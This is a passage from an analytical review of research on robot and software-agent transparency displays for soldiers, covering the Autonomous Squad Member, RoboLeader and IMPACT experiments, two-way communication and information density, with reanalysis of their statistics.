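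After a robot makes a real mistake, evidence may persuade people more than reasons do. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) examined robots that reacted to their own errors with facial expressions and sounds during construction-style tasks. The expressions made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. People became less willing to give the robot further tasks after as few as two errors. In information-gathering tasks, the study linked better recovery to evidence that people could check, such as a photograph of the workspace. Information gathering was also the only job in which transparency raised trust in the ASM, but that result is too uncertain to support much of a comparison.

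Transparency can also change whom people blame. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted what people remembered, in one case about taking medication. The robot's transparency was not significantly associated with their trust or decisions, but fewer people in the high-transparency condition attributed the discrepancy to human error. That would be better if the robot was wrong but worse if the person had forgotten the medication.

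## Does it help if the person and the robot can exchange information?

Researchers have not yet shown that two-way communication makes a person and a robot work better together. In a 2019 experiment, participants had a better opinion of a robot that asked them questions, but they missed slightly more of the events they were watching for and understood the situation no better. However, that robot never misjudged its teammate, so the most obvious benefit of being able to reply, correcting the robot's mistakes, is still untested.

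### Why the researchers wanted people to be able to answer

The ASM's display let participants see when the robot had misinterpreted what the squad was doing, but they could not tell it. In the third experiment, where the robot sometimes misinterpreted the situation, participants could only give it lower ratings afterwards.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes the squad assessment as a first step towards two-way transparency, in which the robot also learns what its human teammates want and why. The researchers expected this to let people and robots correct each other's errors. They also hoped it would help with overloaded displays, since the robot could show less once it had learned what a person needed. They offered no experiment to support either idea.

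### The 2018 revision of the SAT model

In the original SAT model, information flows from the robot to the person. In the 2018 revision, called the dynamic SAT model, the person and the robot share their goals, reasoning and projections with each other. In this version, both also need to know which tasks belong to the person, which belong to the robot and which they share.

The revision also describes how the robot's goals, reasoning and projections affect one another. The 2018 review illustrates this with an imaginary vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign.

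| A change in | affects | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and actions | Projections | The vehicle chooses the tree first, so it expects to reach the tree and not the sign |
| Goals and actions | Reasoning | It considers only what could help or hinder it on the way to the tree |
| Reasoning | Projections | It meets an obstruction and changes its forecast |
| Projections | Reasoning | It uses what it has learned about the obstruction to plan the next trip |
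| Reasoning | Goals and actions | It picks a route to the sign that avoids the obstruction |
| Projections | Goals and actions | It gets stuck in mud, notices that it is not where it expected to be, and makes getting out its new goal |

A human teammate can step in at any of these points. In the example, the person could tell the vehicle to visit the sign first, say that the obstruction is gone, or warn that the new route is muddy, which would have kept the vehicle out of the mud.

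The review calls the person's access to the robot's decisions a "privileged loop". *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019) describes the human as the "senior partner", who can change how much weight the robot gives its priorities or change the plan directly.

The dynamic model is a proposal for designers, based largely on research into human teams. It doesn't specify how often the person and the robot should communicate or account for the attention this takes, which is a serious omission when the person also has to watch for snipers.

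### Did the ASM ever get its controls?

According to the review, the ASM's at-a-glance module would get controls that let a person change the priority of the robot's constraints, and a study would test them. In their May 2022 follow-up report, Wright and colleagues wrote that the effects of letting a person change the robot's goals and motivations had "yet to be explored". No later test or description of a working version seems to have been published. IMPACT, the base-defence project, let operators set priorities and revise constraints, but under much less time pressure.

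Controls for the ASM would have been harder to design than they sound. In the invented ditch example, the urgency of saving resources is 0.8 and a soldier wants the robot to drive straight through. Raising the urgency of saving time from 0.4 to 0.85 makes time the top-ranked motivator, so the icon changes, but going round still scores higher, at 0.98 to 0.93. The robot drives through only when the urgency of saving time passes 0.93. A soldier who saw the icon change and the robot still turn left to go round could reasonably conclude that it was broken.

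Ordering the robot to go straight on would avoid this problem. If engineers have filled in the ditch, the soldier should correct the map rather than the robot's priorities, because only the map is wrong.

### Lakhmani's experiment with a robot that asks questions

Shan Lakhmani, who had worked on the ASM's display, tested a limited form of two-way communication for a doctorate at the University of Central Florida (*Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, 2019). Each participant worked with a simulated robot to keep people out of a building. The robot searched the building while the participant watched the area outside on another screen, clicking a button to identify each person, vehicle, obstacle or intruder. The participant alerted the robot when somebody approached the entrance, and the robot chased intruders away.

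Lakhmani recruited 49 people and analysed the results of 40, with an average age of 21. Each completed four scenarios of about six minutes, in a counterbalanced order. The scenarios combined two displays with two ways of communicating:

- **Display.** The plainer display had one at-a-glance module, with the robot's goal, priority and expected outcome. The fuller one added a second module with three more icons, showing what the robot took the participant's goal, priority and expected outcome to be.
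- **Communication.** In two scenarios the robot only provided information. In the other two it also asked, at each event, "What is your current priority?" The participant clicked on either information flow or robot safety.

Lakhmani expected the questions to slow people down and cause errors, but also to improve their situation awareness, trust and opinion of the robot. The table gives the averages.

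| Measure | One module, no questions | One module, questions | Two modules, no questions | Two modules, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications (out of 28) | 27.30 | 26.28 | 26.58 | 26.70 |
| Missed events | 0.58 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| All SA probes answered correctly | 66% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Level 2 SA (understanding) | 72% | 72% | 76% | 77% |
| Level 3 SA (projection) | 42% | 44% | 44% | 43% |
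| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.7 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 47.3 |

#### Performance

When the robot asked questions, participants missed an average of 1.15 events per scenario, compared with 0.84 when it did not (p = 0.04), and identified fewer events correctly (p = 0.02). They did not click the wrong button significantly more often or take significantly longer on the events they identified correctly. This suggests that they still recognised what they saw but sometimes ran out of time while answering the robot.

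The questions reduced correct identifications only on the plainer display. The second module seems to have reduced them too, since people did best with neither the module nor the questions, and worse by about the same amount with either or both. This evidence is weak. Lakhmani reports p = 0.05 for the interaction between display and questions, but the p-value calculated from the underlying statistic is about 0.053, just above the usual threshold for significance.

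Lakhmani, Wright and colleagues (2019) report the same pattern in *Exploring the Effect of Communication Patterns and Transparency on Performance*. Their participants are almost certainly the same, so the paper does not count as a replication.

#### Situation awareness, trust and workload

Neither the questions nor the second module significantly changed situation awareness. Level 2 awareness came closest to a significant improvement and was about five points higher with the second module (p = 0.07). But one of the level 2 probes asked for the participant's own current priority, which the second module displayed as an icon, so some participants may have just remembered the icon.

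The dissertation reports an identical test result for level 3 awareness, which is probably a copying error because the averages with one module and with two are both about 43 percent. Lakhmani's suggestion that a better version of the second module might improve people's projections therefore has little support.

One level 3 probe asked whether the participant's projected outcome would change if their priority were different, which requires some understanding of how priority and outcome are connected. The second ASM experiment had no probe of this kind. Lakhmani did not report the answers to this probe separately.

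Trust did not differ significantly either. As in the first ASM experiment, the questionnaire was about automation in general, so it measured trust in the robot only indirectly. The size of any difference is also uncertain, because the dissertation's table of trust scores repeats averages across different conditions.

Workload ratings barely changed, averaging about 45 with the robot's questions and 44 without them, so participants evidently missed more events without feeling busier. For a soldier, that would be worse than feeling burdened by the questions, because someone who notices the strain can choose to ignore the robot.

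#### Opinions of the robot

The questions did improve people's impression of the robot. On five-point scales, they rated the robot that asked questions as more animate (2.87 against 2.67), likeable (3.33 against 3.14) and intelligent (3.91 against 3.67), even though it only offered the same two options each time. A robot that seems more intelligent without being more capable could encourage overtrust, although participants' trust did not rise here.

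Lakhmani ran 45 main tests and treated six results as significant, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.05. Around two of the 45 would come out significant by chance if nothing had any effect, so some of these findings may be false positives.

### When is a question worth the interruption?

Suppose that *p* is the chance that the robot is wrong and the person's answer corrects it, *b* is the benefit of that correction, and *c* is the cost of the attention it takes. A question is worth asking if

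*p* × *b* > *c*

In Lakhmani's experiment, the robot never misread the participant's priorities (*p* = 0), and the scenario was scripted, so the participant's answers could not improve the outcome. Lakhmani acknowledges both points. The experiment therefore measured the drawbacks of answering when answers could not help the team.

The increase in missed events was fairly small, at 0.31 per six-minute scenario, or about one every 19 minutes. If answering the robot's questions prevented one equally harmful bad decision in that time, the benefit would offset the harm. But the harm could be much greater for someone on patrol than for a student sitting between two monitors.

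Wright and colleagues came closer to testing correction in their 2022 report. The task was similar, but the robot also tried to judge whether people entering the area were dangerous and what they were doing. It then asked the participant whether it was right, and participants who thought it was wrong could choose from three other descriptions. This time *p* was above zero, but *b* was not, because the answers had no effect on how the simulation turned out. The study also had no group whose robot only provided information, so it can't show whether exchanging information is better than only receiving it.

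The researchers varied whether the robot responded to the participant's answer. For 17 participants, it replied that it agreed or disagreed, and for the other 15 the exchange ended with their answer. Trust and situation awareness did not differ between the groups. But in heavy traffic, participants whose robot replied took 6.0 seconds to identify a dangerous person, compared with 4.0 seconds in the other group (p = 0.022). In light traffic, both groups took about four seconds. With so few people and so many comparisons, this result could be due to chance, but it makes sense that people would have less time for a robot's reply when they were busy.

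One way to reduce the burden of exchanging information is to let the person decide when to answer. Wright and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Terrence Fong and colleagues in which people guided a robot through a congested area. Some finished what they were doing before answering the robot's questions. None asked the robot anything, although they could have. A squad robot that relied on people to speak up might therefore go uncorrected, so it probably needs to ask when it is unsure and the answer would change what it does.

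Recent work suggests robots can be selective about when they interrupt. *See Something, Say Something* (2026) tested a mobile robot that judged how serious a hazard was in context before warning anyone. Of the people who watched both this robot and one with fixed priorities, 78 percent preferred the selective one, which also raised fewer unnecessary alarms. But the communication was one-way, and participants again only watched.

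### Robots that can hold a conversation

The only input Lakhmani's robot could accept was one of two clicks, and even the ASM's own decision software could process only a small set of mission phrases.

Language models now let robots handle far more varied speech. *Gaze-supported Large Language Model Framework for Bi-directional Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) compared a robot controlled by a language model with one that followed a script. Both robots gave spoken instructions and pointed at objects. Participants' confidence ratings averaged 5.6 with the language model and 4.4 with the script (p = 0.039). Usability and cognitive load did not differ significantly. A 1.2-point difference with a p-value so close to 0.05 implies a small sample, probably fewer than 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in load.

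Participants found the language model's responses clear, but some complained of inappropriate answers and long delays. The scripted robot repeated itself. Such delays would matter more under fire than at a table, because the squad may have moved before the robot replies. In interviews for *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), a study of people using several robots at once, participants also said that slow responses could reduce their trust.

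Robots can still fail completely to recognize or understand speech. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), a small pilot study of robots that respond to the person they work with, reported that problems with spoken language were a central constraint.

A small, specialised vocabulary may suit a squad better than open conversation. Barnes and colleagues argued in 2019 that it could be more efficient for simple commands. They also argued that software struggled with the ambiguity of ordinary speech, though language models have since weakened that argument. Their practical argument still holds, because "Ditch filled, go straight" takes a second or two to say and gives the robot both the fact it lacks and the action the soldier wants. A robot that needs only a few such phrases also has fewer ways to misinterpret them.

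## How much information should the display show at once?

The ASM experiments support showing a robot's forecasts alongside its status and reasons, at least when the robot is reliable, but they don't establish how much information is too much. Three related lines of Army research suggest that whether each item helps with the decision at hand matters more than information density, the amount of transparency information on the display at once. Extra information can also slow people down without making them feel busier.

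### Did trust really peak at different points?

In the first experiment, trust rose only in the group that saw status and reasons. In the second, trust was highest when the display also included forecasts, and marking those forecasts as uncertain brought no measurable gain. Taken alone, these two results conflict on whether a display should include forecasts.

Much of the contradiction comes from comparing displays that don't match. In the first experiment, Boyce and colleagues showed group 3 both forecasts and uncertainty markings, so no group saw forecasts alone, as in SAT 1+2+3, the display that participants trusted most in the second experiment.

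| First experiment | Closest display in the second experiment |
|---|---|
| Group 1: status | SAT 1 |
| Group 2: reasons added | SAT 1+2 |
| No equivalent | SAT 1+2+3 |
| Group 3: forecasts and uncertainty added | SAT 1+2+3+U |

Neither experiment found a significant difference in trust between any two of the three kinds of display that both tested. The results are therefore compatible, but the first experiment was so small that almost any result from the second would have been compatible with it.

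If forecasts did work better the second time, the new icons may be the reason. The first display showed forecasts as a second set of the same four resource icons, and nobody in group 3 named them as useful. The redesign put a single predicted effect beside the action that would cause it. This is a plausible improvement, but the researchers also changed the task and the experimental design, so the data can't show whether the new icons helped.

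The second task could also have made forecasts more valuable. Someone who is also looking for threats has less time to work out where the robot is heading, so a display that predicts this may help them more. Neither experiment varied the number of tasks, so this can't be tested with the existing data either.

The remaining explanation is that people in the second experiment used all four displays and could see what the plainer ones lacked. The original scores could be used to test this roughly, by comparing only each participant's first session, as if the experiment had used separate groups. If the researchers fully balanced the order of the displays, each group would have about 15 of the 60 participants. Groups of that size made the first experiment uninformative, so this test would have the same weakness.

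### Amount and kind rose together

In both experiments, each display added something to the previous one, so a display with forecasts always showed more than one without them. An improvement in scores could have come from the forecasts alone or from their combination with the information already there. If scores didn't improve, the new item might have been useless, or it might have been useful but hard to pick out from everything else on the screen.

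A little algebra shows what the second experiment could and couldn't measure. Let *s* be the average score with status alone, *r* the effect of adding reasons, *f* the effect of adding forecasts, and *x* any additional effect of having reasons and forecasts together. Then

SAT 1 = *s*

SAT 1+2 = *s* + *r*

SAT 1+2+3 = *s* + *r* + *f* + *x*

Subtracting the second line from the third leaves *f* + *x*. In the experiment, this sum was positive for trust and for awareness of the robot's reasons and future, but the results can't show how much of the benefit came from each term. If forecasts work by themselves, a designer with a tiny screen could leave out the reasons. If forecasts help mainly by making the reasons understandable, leaving out the reasons would lose most of the benefit.

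The same problem applies to the uncertainty information, because the researchers added it last and participants saw it only on the fullest display. A faint block signaling uncertainty might be more useful on a screen that showed only an action and its outcome.

Neither experiment controlled for how crowded the display was. A simple control would add an icon irrelevant to the task, such as one showing the temperature inside the robot's casing. If that icon lowered scores as much as a relevant one did, crowding would be a reasonable explanation. Without such a control, too much information is only one possible explanation for why a display did worse than expected.

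### Would the action and the outcome be enough?

In 2014, Chen and colleagues suggested that a person short of time might need only the agent's proposed action and its projected outcome, which are levels 1 and 3 of the SAT model. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this. None of the three ASM experiments tested it, because every display that showed forecasts also showed reasons.

The ditch example shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose the squad has to reach the rally point within five minutes. If the display shows a detour and an arrival ten minutes late, the soldier can see at once that the plan won't work. If it shows an icon indicating that the robot is saving resources, the soldier has to work out the delay.

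But the forecast doesn't show whether the delay is avoidable. The robot may be going round the ditch because it can't cross it, in which case ordering it straight on would strand the supplies. Or it may be able to cross, but only by using a lot of battery charge, and have prioritised saving charge over saving time. The soldier should respond differently in each case, but the action and the expected delay look the same.

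The second experiment can't settle the matter, although it is tempting to think that it does. SAT 1+2 did not significantly outperform SAT 1, which suggests that *r* is small and that reasons are dispensable. However, the loss from removing reasons from the full display is

SAT 1+2+3 − SAT 1+3 = (*s* + *r* + *f* + *x*) − (*s* + *f*) = *r* + *x*

The loss could be large even if *r* is zero, because *x* is still unknown. Finding it requires the missing display.

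| Display | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| Status | The baseline |
| Status and reasons | Whether reasons help without forecasts |
| Status and forecasts | Whether forecasts help without reasons |
| Status, reasons and forecasts | Whether reasons and forecasts help each other |
| Status, forecasts and an irrelevant icon | Whether a third item does harm merely by being there |

Each participant would use these displays under two time conditions, perhaps a two-second glance and unlimited time, and then accept or override the robot's plan. Some of the bad plans should be recognisable from the forecast alone, and others only from the reason. Asking participants to name the robot's reason would be unfair to those who hadn't seen it, a flaw that also spoiled several questions in the first ASM experiment.

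The claim that two levels are "enough" also calls for a different kind of statistical test. Failing to find a difference wouldn't establish it, since a small experiment fails to find most things. The researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a loss they could accept and then show that the true loss was smaller. If removing reasons did no harm at all, the smallest loss that *n* people could rule out, with 80 percent power and a one-sided 5 percent test, would be about

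2.49 × σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

Here σ is the spread of scores and ρ is the correlation between a person's scores on two displays. With 60 people and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 0.32σ. Ruling out a loss of 0.2σ, which is small by convention, would take about 155 people.

### Routing a squad took longer but went wrong less often

In a route-planning experiment, more information clearly helped people who had several resources to manage. In *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015), 120 people remotely guided a simulated squad through a town. The simulation paused at each of ten decision points, and the participant chose one of three routes.

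Sixty participants managed only the soldiers' energy. The other 60 also managed the battery and fuel of a robot accompanying the squad, which the screen labelled "ASM". In each half, 20 people used each display:

- **Colours.** Each route was red, yellow or green, according to the energy and time it required.
- **Figures.** A text box and a bar graph added the exact requirements of each route.
- **Forecast.** A second bar graph projected resource use for the rest of the mission if the participant kept choosing similar routes.

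Three colours gave enough information to people who managed only the soldiers' energy. All 60 finished with enough energy, and the time they took to choose did not differ significantly between displays. Among people with the figures display, those who relied mainly on colours or gauges used less energy than those who relied on the figures and graph (76.0 units against 81.3, p = 0.031).

Adding the robot changed this. A single colour can't show that a route uses little battery power but a lot of fuel. The table shows the results for people who also had to manage the robot.

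| Measure | Colours | Figures added | Forecast added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished with too little robot battery or fuel | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time per decision | 9.2 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 18.3 seconds |
| Robot fuel used | 88.7 units | 85.5 units | 87.6 units |

The difference in failures is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.007, calculated from the published statistic). Nearly all of the improvement came with the figures. The drop from five failures to three with the forecast could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.70 by Fisher's exact test), so the experiment gives no good evidence that the forecast was worth adding.

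People took significantly longer to choose with either of the fuller displays than with colours alone. Adding the forecast to the figures display lengthened each decision by 2.5 seconds, but this difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 1.7 seconds less to 6.7 seconds more. The delay shrank with practice, and by the tenth decision all three groups took about the same time.

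Wright and colleagues concluded that people in a human-agent team can process only so much information. Their main evidence was that participants stopped agreeing on what to look at. Participants clearly favoured the bar graph when they had one resource to manage, but divided about equally among four sources of information when they had three resources and the fullest display. Most in that condition did not find the forecast useful. Boyce and colleagues were probably referring to this route-planning work when they described people with a lot of information falling back on the basics.

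But people can disagree about the best source without being confused, and the group with four favourite sources had the fewest failures. People may also have been right to neglect the forecast, because it assumed that they would keep making similar choices, and somebody who notices that fuel is running low will make a different one. The researchers noted that taking longer doesn't necessarily mean having too much to process, and they listed their failure to measure workload among the study's limitations.

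Some of the failures had little to do with the display. Participants needed to finish with five units of soldier energy but finished with about 18, whatever information they had, while a third of them ran short of something the robot needed. Better graphs might not change this preference for saving the soldiers' energy.

### How one extra line undid the benefit of a reason

The strongest evidence that extra information can do harm comes from RoboLeader, a software agent that helped people manage a convoy. Wright and colleagues describe two experiments with it in their 2017 report. In the first, 60 participants supervised their own vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle, and a drone. They also watched for hostile targets and answered messages from a commander.

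RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes over three missions, and six of the suggestions were wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones by comparing them with the commander's messages, which confirmed whether there was activity in an area. Accepting a wrong suggestion counted as complacent behaviour. Twenty people saw each version of RoboLeader's messages.

| What the message contained | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of six |
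|---|---|
| The recommended change of route | 3.25 |
| The recommendation and a reason, such as dense fog | 1.14 |
| The recommendation, the reason and the age of the report about it, such as one hour | 2.65 |

Giving a reason cut the share of bad advice that people accepted from 54 percent to 19 percent. Adding the age of the report raised the share back up to 44 percent. Both changes were significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.016).

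Wright and colleagues wrote that the additional transparency had begun to overwhelm participants, but they also blamed the ambiguity of the new information. Ambiguity is the much better explanation. The addition was one short line with a number, on a screen that already had a map, four camera views and two streams of messages, so it is unlikely to have given participants too much to read.

The number was hard to use, though, because fog reported an hour ago might still be there or might have lifted. Perhaps "one hour" also sounded recent enough to make the report seem credible, even though the commander had already contradicted it. An experiment could separate these possibilities by replacing the report's age with an equally short but unambiguous line, such as "Fog now cleared".

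In the second RoboLeader experiment, the map gave participants more information by showing hazards on the suggested route as well as the original one. This time, giving reasons had little effect on complacent behaviour. Reasons seem to be most valuable when they tell people something they can't see for themselves. The ambiguous line still appeared to encourage complacency, but people differed in how they responded. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, participants less prone to complacency did better than the others when RoboLeader gave its reasons, whether or not it also gave the age of the report.

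The first RoboLeader experiment also suggests that trust and usability ratings can be a poor guide to choosing a display. People who saw only the reason accepted the fewest bad suggestions. Bhaskara reports that they also had the lowest average trust in RoboLeader and rated its usability significantly lower than either other group did. Lower trust was appropriate because RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time. A designer who picked the display with the highest ratings would have picked one that led to worse decisions. Choosing a display by the trust scores in the second ASM experiment could be a similar mistake, because participants never had to reject a bad plan.

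### Uncertainty helped when people had to choose a plan

The two IMPACT experiments gave participants a decision to make, and uncertainty information was more useful there than in the second ASM experiment. College students chose between two plans for a group of unmanned vehicles after the software recommended one. In the first IMPACT experiment, Mercado and colleagues compared a basic plan, a plan with reasons, and a plan with reasons, projections and uncertainty. Bhaskara's figures for how people used the advice give these rates:

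| Display | Accepted good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Reasons added | 87% | 67% |
| Projections and uncertainty added | 89% | 81% |

If two in three recommendations were good, people would choose correctly 69 percent of the time with the basic plan, 80 percent when the display added reasons and 86 percent with the fullest display. Adding reasons helped people both accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. The information added in the fullest display helped almost entirely with rejecting bad ones, and it did not significantly increase response time or workload.

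This contrasts with the six pooled experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, in which more transparency helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice. The results may differ because the displays disclosed different things. Mercado and colleagues' display included statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". People can learn from such a statement what to check, which they may not learn from a general explanation of the software's calculations. It is also more informative than a confidence figure alone, which failed to improve decisions in a 2024 experiment.

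The ASM's semi-opaque blocks were closer to a confidence figure. Adding the cause of the doubt, such as "old map", would make the display denser but might make the uncertainty easier to use. Neither IMPACT nor the ASM project tested that addition on a display that a person has to read at a glance.

Stowers and colleagues ran the second IMPACT experiment, which separated uncertainty from the other projections. According to the 2018 review, people again performed best with the fullest display and their workload again did not rise, but they took significantly longer to respond as the displays became more transparent. The researchers had moved the explanations away from the map into a separate area, made up mostly of text and a sliding scale, which may explain why the extra information slowed people in this experiment but not in the earlier one.

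According to Bhaskara, people made the best decisions with the display that received the lowest usability scores, although the paper she reviewed did not report whether the difference in usability was significant. As with RoboLeader, people's opinion of a display was a poor guide to how well they made decisions with it.

An operator planning the defence of a base, with two minutes for each decision, can tolerate a delay, but a soldier under fire may have to act before reading the third icon. The same information could therefore be worth showing to the operator but not to the soldier, even if it improved their decisions equally.

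### Can a display show too much?

Two summaries of this research differ. Bhaskara concluded in 2017 that some transparency seemed to improve performance, but too much could make it worse. In slides from July 2021, Chen summarised the effect of increasing transparency as "better operator performance without increases in workload". The table lists what happened when researchers added the last item to each display.

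| Experiment | Last item added | Knowledge or decisions | Time | Workload ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ASM | Forecasts with uncertainty | No significant change overall | Not reported | No significant difference |
| Second ASM | Uncertainty | No significant change | Longer eye fixations as displays showed more | No significant difference |
| Third ASM | Underlying logic | No significant change | Not reported | No significant difference |
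| Routing, with robot | Forecast | Three failures instead of five, easily chance | Slightly longer, not significant | Not measured |
| First RoboLeader | Age of the report | More bad advice accepted | No significant difference overall | No significant difference |
| First IMPACT | Projections and uncertainty | More bad advice rejected | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Second IMPACT | Uncertainty | Best performance | Longer as displays showed more | No increase |

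Only the RoboLeader row shows clear harm to decisions, and the item that caused it was ambiguous. Bhaskara also counted the routing research as evidence of harm, because participants with the forecast used more of the robot's fuel than those with figures alone. She described that difference as significant, citing another 2015 paper by the same four researchers, apparently on the same experiments.

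The full report gives weaker results. The overall difference in fuel use narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). The report doesn't give a p-value for the comparison between figures and forecast, but the method it used for the other pairs gives about 0.11. Participants only had to finish with at least ten units of fuel, not use as little as possible, and slightly more of them met that goal with the forecast than without it.

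In Bhaskara's other example, the second ASM experiment, the two fullest displays did not differ significantly, so it isn't evidence of harm either. In the first ASM experiment, people shown forecasts were worse at recalling which resource had just dropped. This is slightly better evidence of harm, but they may have confused two similar sets of icons rather than been overloaded.

The evidence for a general "too much information" effect is therefore thin. There must be some density at which a soldier can no longer find the important icon, but these experiments don't show where it is. Their displays added one or two carefully chosen items at a time, and none came close to showing all the information the robot's software held.

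Chen's summary is right about workload ratings, although several experiments were too small to rule out a moderate increase. A wider review by van de Merwe and colleagues also supports her, since mental workload rose in only two of 17 experiments. One exception is a study by Helldin and colleagues, described in Chen and colleagues' 2018 review. Information about a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty improved people's classification of targets but increased their workload and the time they took.

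Workload ratings can also miss problems that appear in other measures. People in the second IMPACT experiment took longer to respond but didn't report more work. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), from the RoboLeader team, reported increased effort together with more complacent behaviour, though Bhaskara found no significant effect on overall workload ratings. A person who saves effort, for example by accepting whatever the agent recommends, may not feel overworked.

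The other half of Chen's summary, that performance improves as transparency increases, is too broad. It fits IMPACT well but the ASM experiments only partly, and RoboLeader participants did worse with the longest message. Chen's slides do not list RoboLeader among the research based on the SAT model, perhaps because the age of a report isn't one of the model's levels. Leaving it out makes the results look more consistent than they are.

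In the same slides, Chen cautioned that the effects of uncertainty on trust were inconsistent, and she listed the effect on workload of explanations generated in real time as a question for future research. This question is more pressing now that language models can produce explanations of any length on demand. An ASM icon took up one small space, but a robot's spoken explanation of a ditch could last until the squad had walked past it.

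Letting people request more detail did not improve decisions when Tatasciore and colleagues tried it, even though their participants had time to make a request. A soldier who has to choose between opening a panel and watching a treeline would probably request detail less often, including when the robot was wrong.

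## Do the results apply to soldiers on the move?

The results may not apply to soldiers on patrol, because nobody seems to have tested the Autonomous Squad Member's icons on anyone who was walking. In the most similar field study, men who received a robot's video as they walked responded to threats more slowly than men who had only a map. Three icons take much less looking than video, so they might slow soldiers' responses less, but the Autonomous Squad Member experiments can't show this.

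### What a patrol has that the laboratory lacked

Boyce and colleagues imagined a soldier glancing at a screen on his body armour, but they tested students at computers, who had slept an average of 7.3 hours the night before. The table lists the conditions a patrol would add and how each might change the results.

| On patrol | Result it could change | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Better awareness with forecasts (second experiment) | Smaller benefit, because the soldier also has to watch the ground and the screen moves with each step |
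| A weapon and a heavy load | Usability ratings, which did not differ reliably between displays | Lower for any display that needs a free hand, such as one that shows details on request |
| Glare and darkness | The lack of any measurable effect from uncertainty markings (second experiment) | Possible harm, because a semi-opaque block may look solid or disappear |
| Danger | The fall in trust after an error (third experiment) | A larger fall, because a mistake could get someone killed |
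| Fatigue | Scores on the SA probes | Lower with every display, and probably lowest where there is most to read |
| A squad to talk to | Better awareness with forecasts (second experiment) | Smaller if a squad mate can already see the ditch, larger if one soldier passes the forecast on to everyone |
| A cost for looking down | Target detection, which the extra logic did not significantly affect (third experiment) | More missed threats with fuller displays |

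These are predictions, and lower scores in the field would not by themselves overturn the experiments, which compared displays with one another. What matters is whether a patrol does more harm to the fuller display than to the plainer one:

benefit on patrol = benefit at a desk − (points lost with the fuller display − points lost with the plainer display)

Suppose forecasts raise awareness by five points when people use the display at a desk. If walking lowers awareness by ten points with or without forecasts, they still raise it by five. But if walking lowers it by ten points without forecasts and 18 with them, the net effect of forecasts is 5 − (18 − 10) = −3 points, and the squad would be better off without them.

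Some differences would favour the fuller display. Participants in the first experiment had about 45 minutes of training, but a soldier could train with the icons for weeks, so an ambiguous motivator icon might become familiar. The soldier could also use the forecasts and uncertainty markings to make decisions, while the participants could only watch.

### Why workload ratings can miss the cost of a glance

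None of the three ASM experiments found a significant rise in workload ratings when the displays showed more information. But a display can cause people to miss threats without raising their workload ratings, because people who miss a threat usually don't know they missed it.

Looking at a display also takes little effort at a desk, because the display and the simulated surroundings are both on screens in front of the participant, who only has to move their eyes. A soldier with a chest-mounted screen has to lower their head, refocus from a distant treeline to the nearby screen, and then find the treeline again.

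The length of each glance matters as well as the total time spent looking down. Suppose that each glance lasts *g* seconds, that one begins every *T* seconds, and that a threat is equally likely to appear at any moment. The chance that it appears during a glance is *g* ÷ *T*, and the soldier then takes another *g* ÷ 2 seconds on average to look up. Averaged over all threats, the delay is

*g*² ÷ (2 × *T*)

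A soldier who looks at the display for 12 seconds in every minute could take twelve one-second glances or four three-second ones. The average delay in noticing a threat is 0.1 seconds with the shorter glances and 0.3 seconds with the longer ones. With three-second glances, the soldier also has a 1 in 15 chance of completely missing someone who steps into view for two seconds. This can't happen with one-second glances, because the person would still be in view before or after the glance.

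Researchers could measure this by having people walk a course with a head-worn eye tracker and staging threats along the way. They would need to record the length of each glance, missed threats, response time and walking speed. Speed matters because people can protect their awareness by slowing down. Walking 10 percent slower than 4 kilometres an hour would add more than three minutes to a two-kilometre patrol, exposing the squad for longer. The eye-tracking result from the second ASM experiment can't replace these measurements because it concerned fixations, and a single glance can contain several.

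One study with soldiers suggests that performance can drop without a clear change in workload ratings. Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018), in *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*, tested 29 soldiers from the Officer Candidate School at Fort Benning, Georgia. The soldiers sat at desktop screens while a simulated patrol moved them through a city, and they clicked on any armed enemies among the people they passed. They could also request reports, as text or images, from a robot on another route, but the simulation kept running while they read.

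| People appearing per minute | Threats detected | Reports requested per route |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 91% | 11.7 |
| 30 | 97% | 12.9 |
| 60 | 88% | 9.2 |

The soldiers detected significantly fewer threats at the fastest rate than at the middle one (p = 0.004). Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between rates (p = 0.161) and averaged below 30 out of 100 at each. The study may have been too small to pick up a moderate rise in workload, and the faster pace made detection harder, rather than the robot's reports. Still, the results show that a steady workload rating is poor evidence that soldiers are noticing everything.

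The soldiers also requested significantly fewer reports when the street was busiest. This was sensible, since they had more to watch, but it is a problem for a display like the ASM's because a soldier would probably look at the robot's reasons least often in a firefight, when the robot would be most likely to change its plan.

On average, the soldiers requested a report every 12.4 seconds, which is probably more often than anyone would check a robot on patrol. The robot could send a new report every ten seconds, and three unsafe reports in a row meant that its route was unsafe, so the soldiers had good reason to check constantly. Soldiers who requested more reports did not detect fewer threats (a correlation of 0.07). But Barber and colleagues suggest that these soldiers may have been more engaged in everything they did, which could hide a harmful effect of checking on threat detection.

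### The case for starting with simulations

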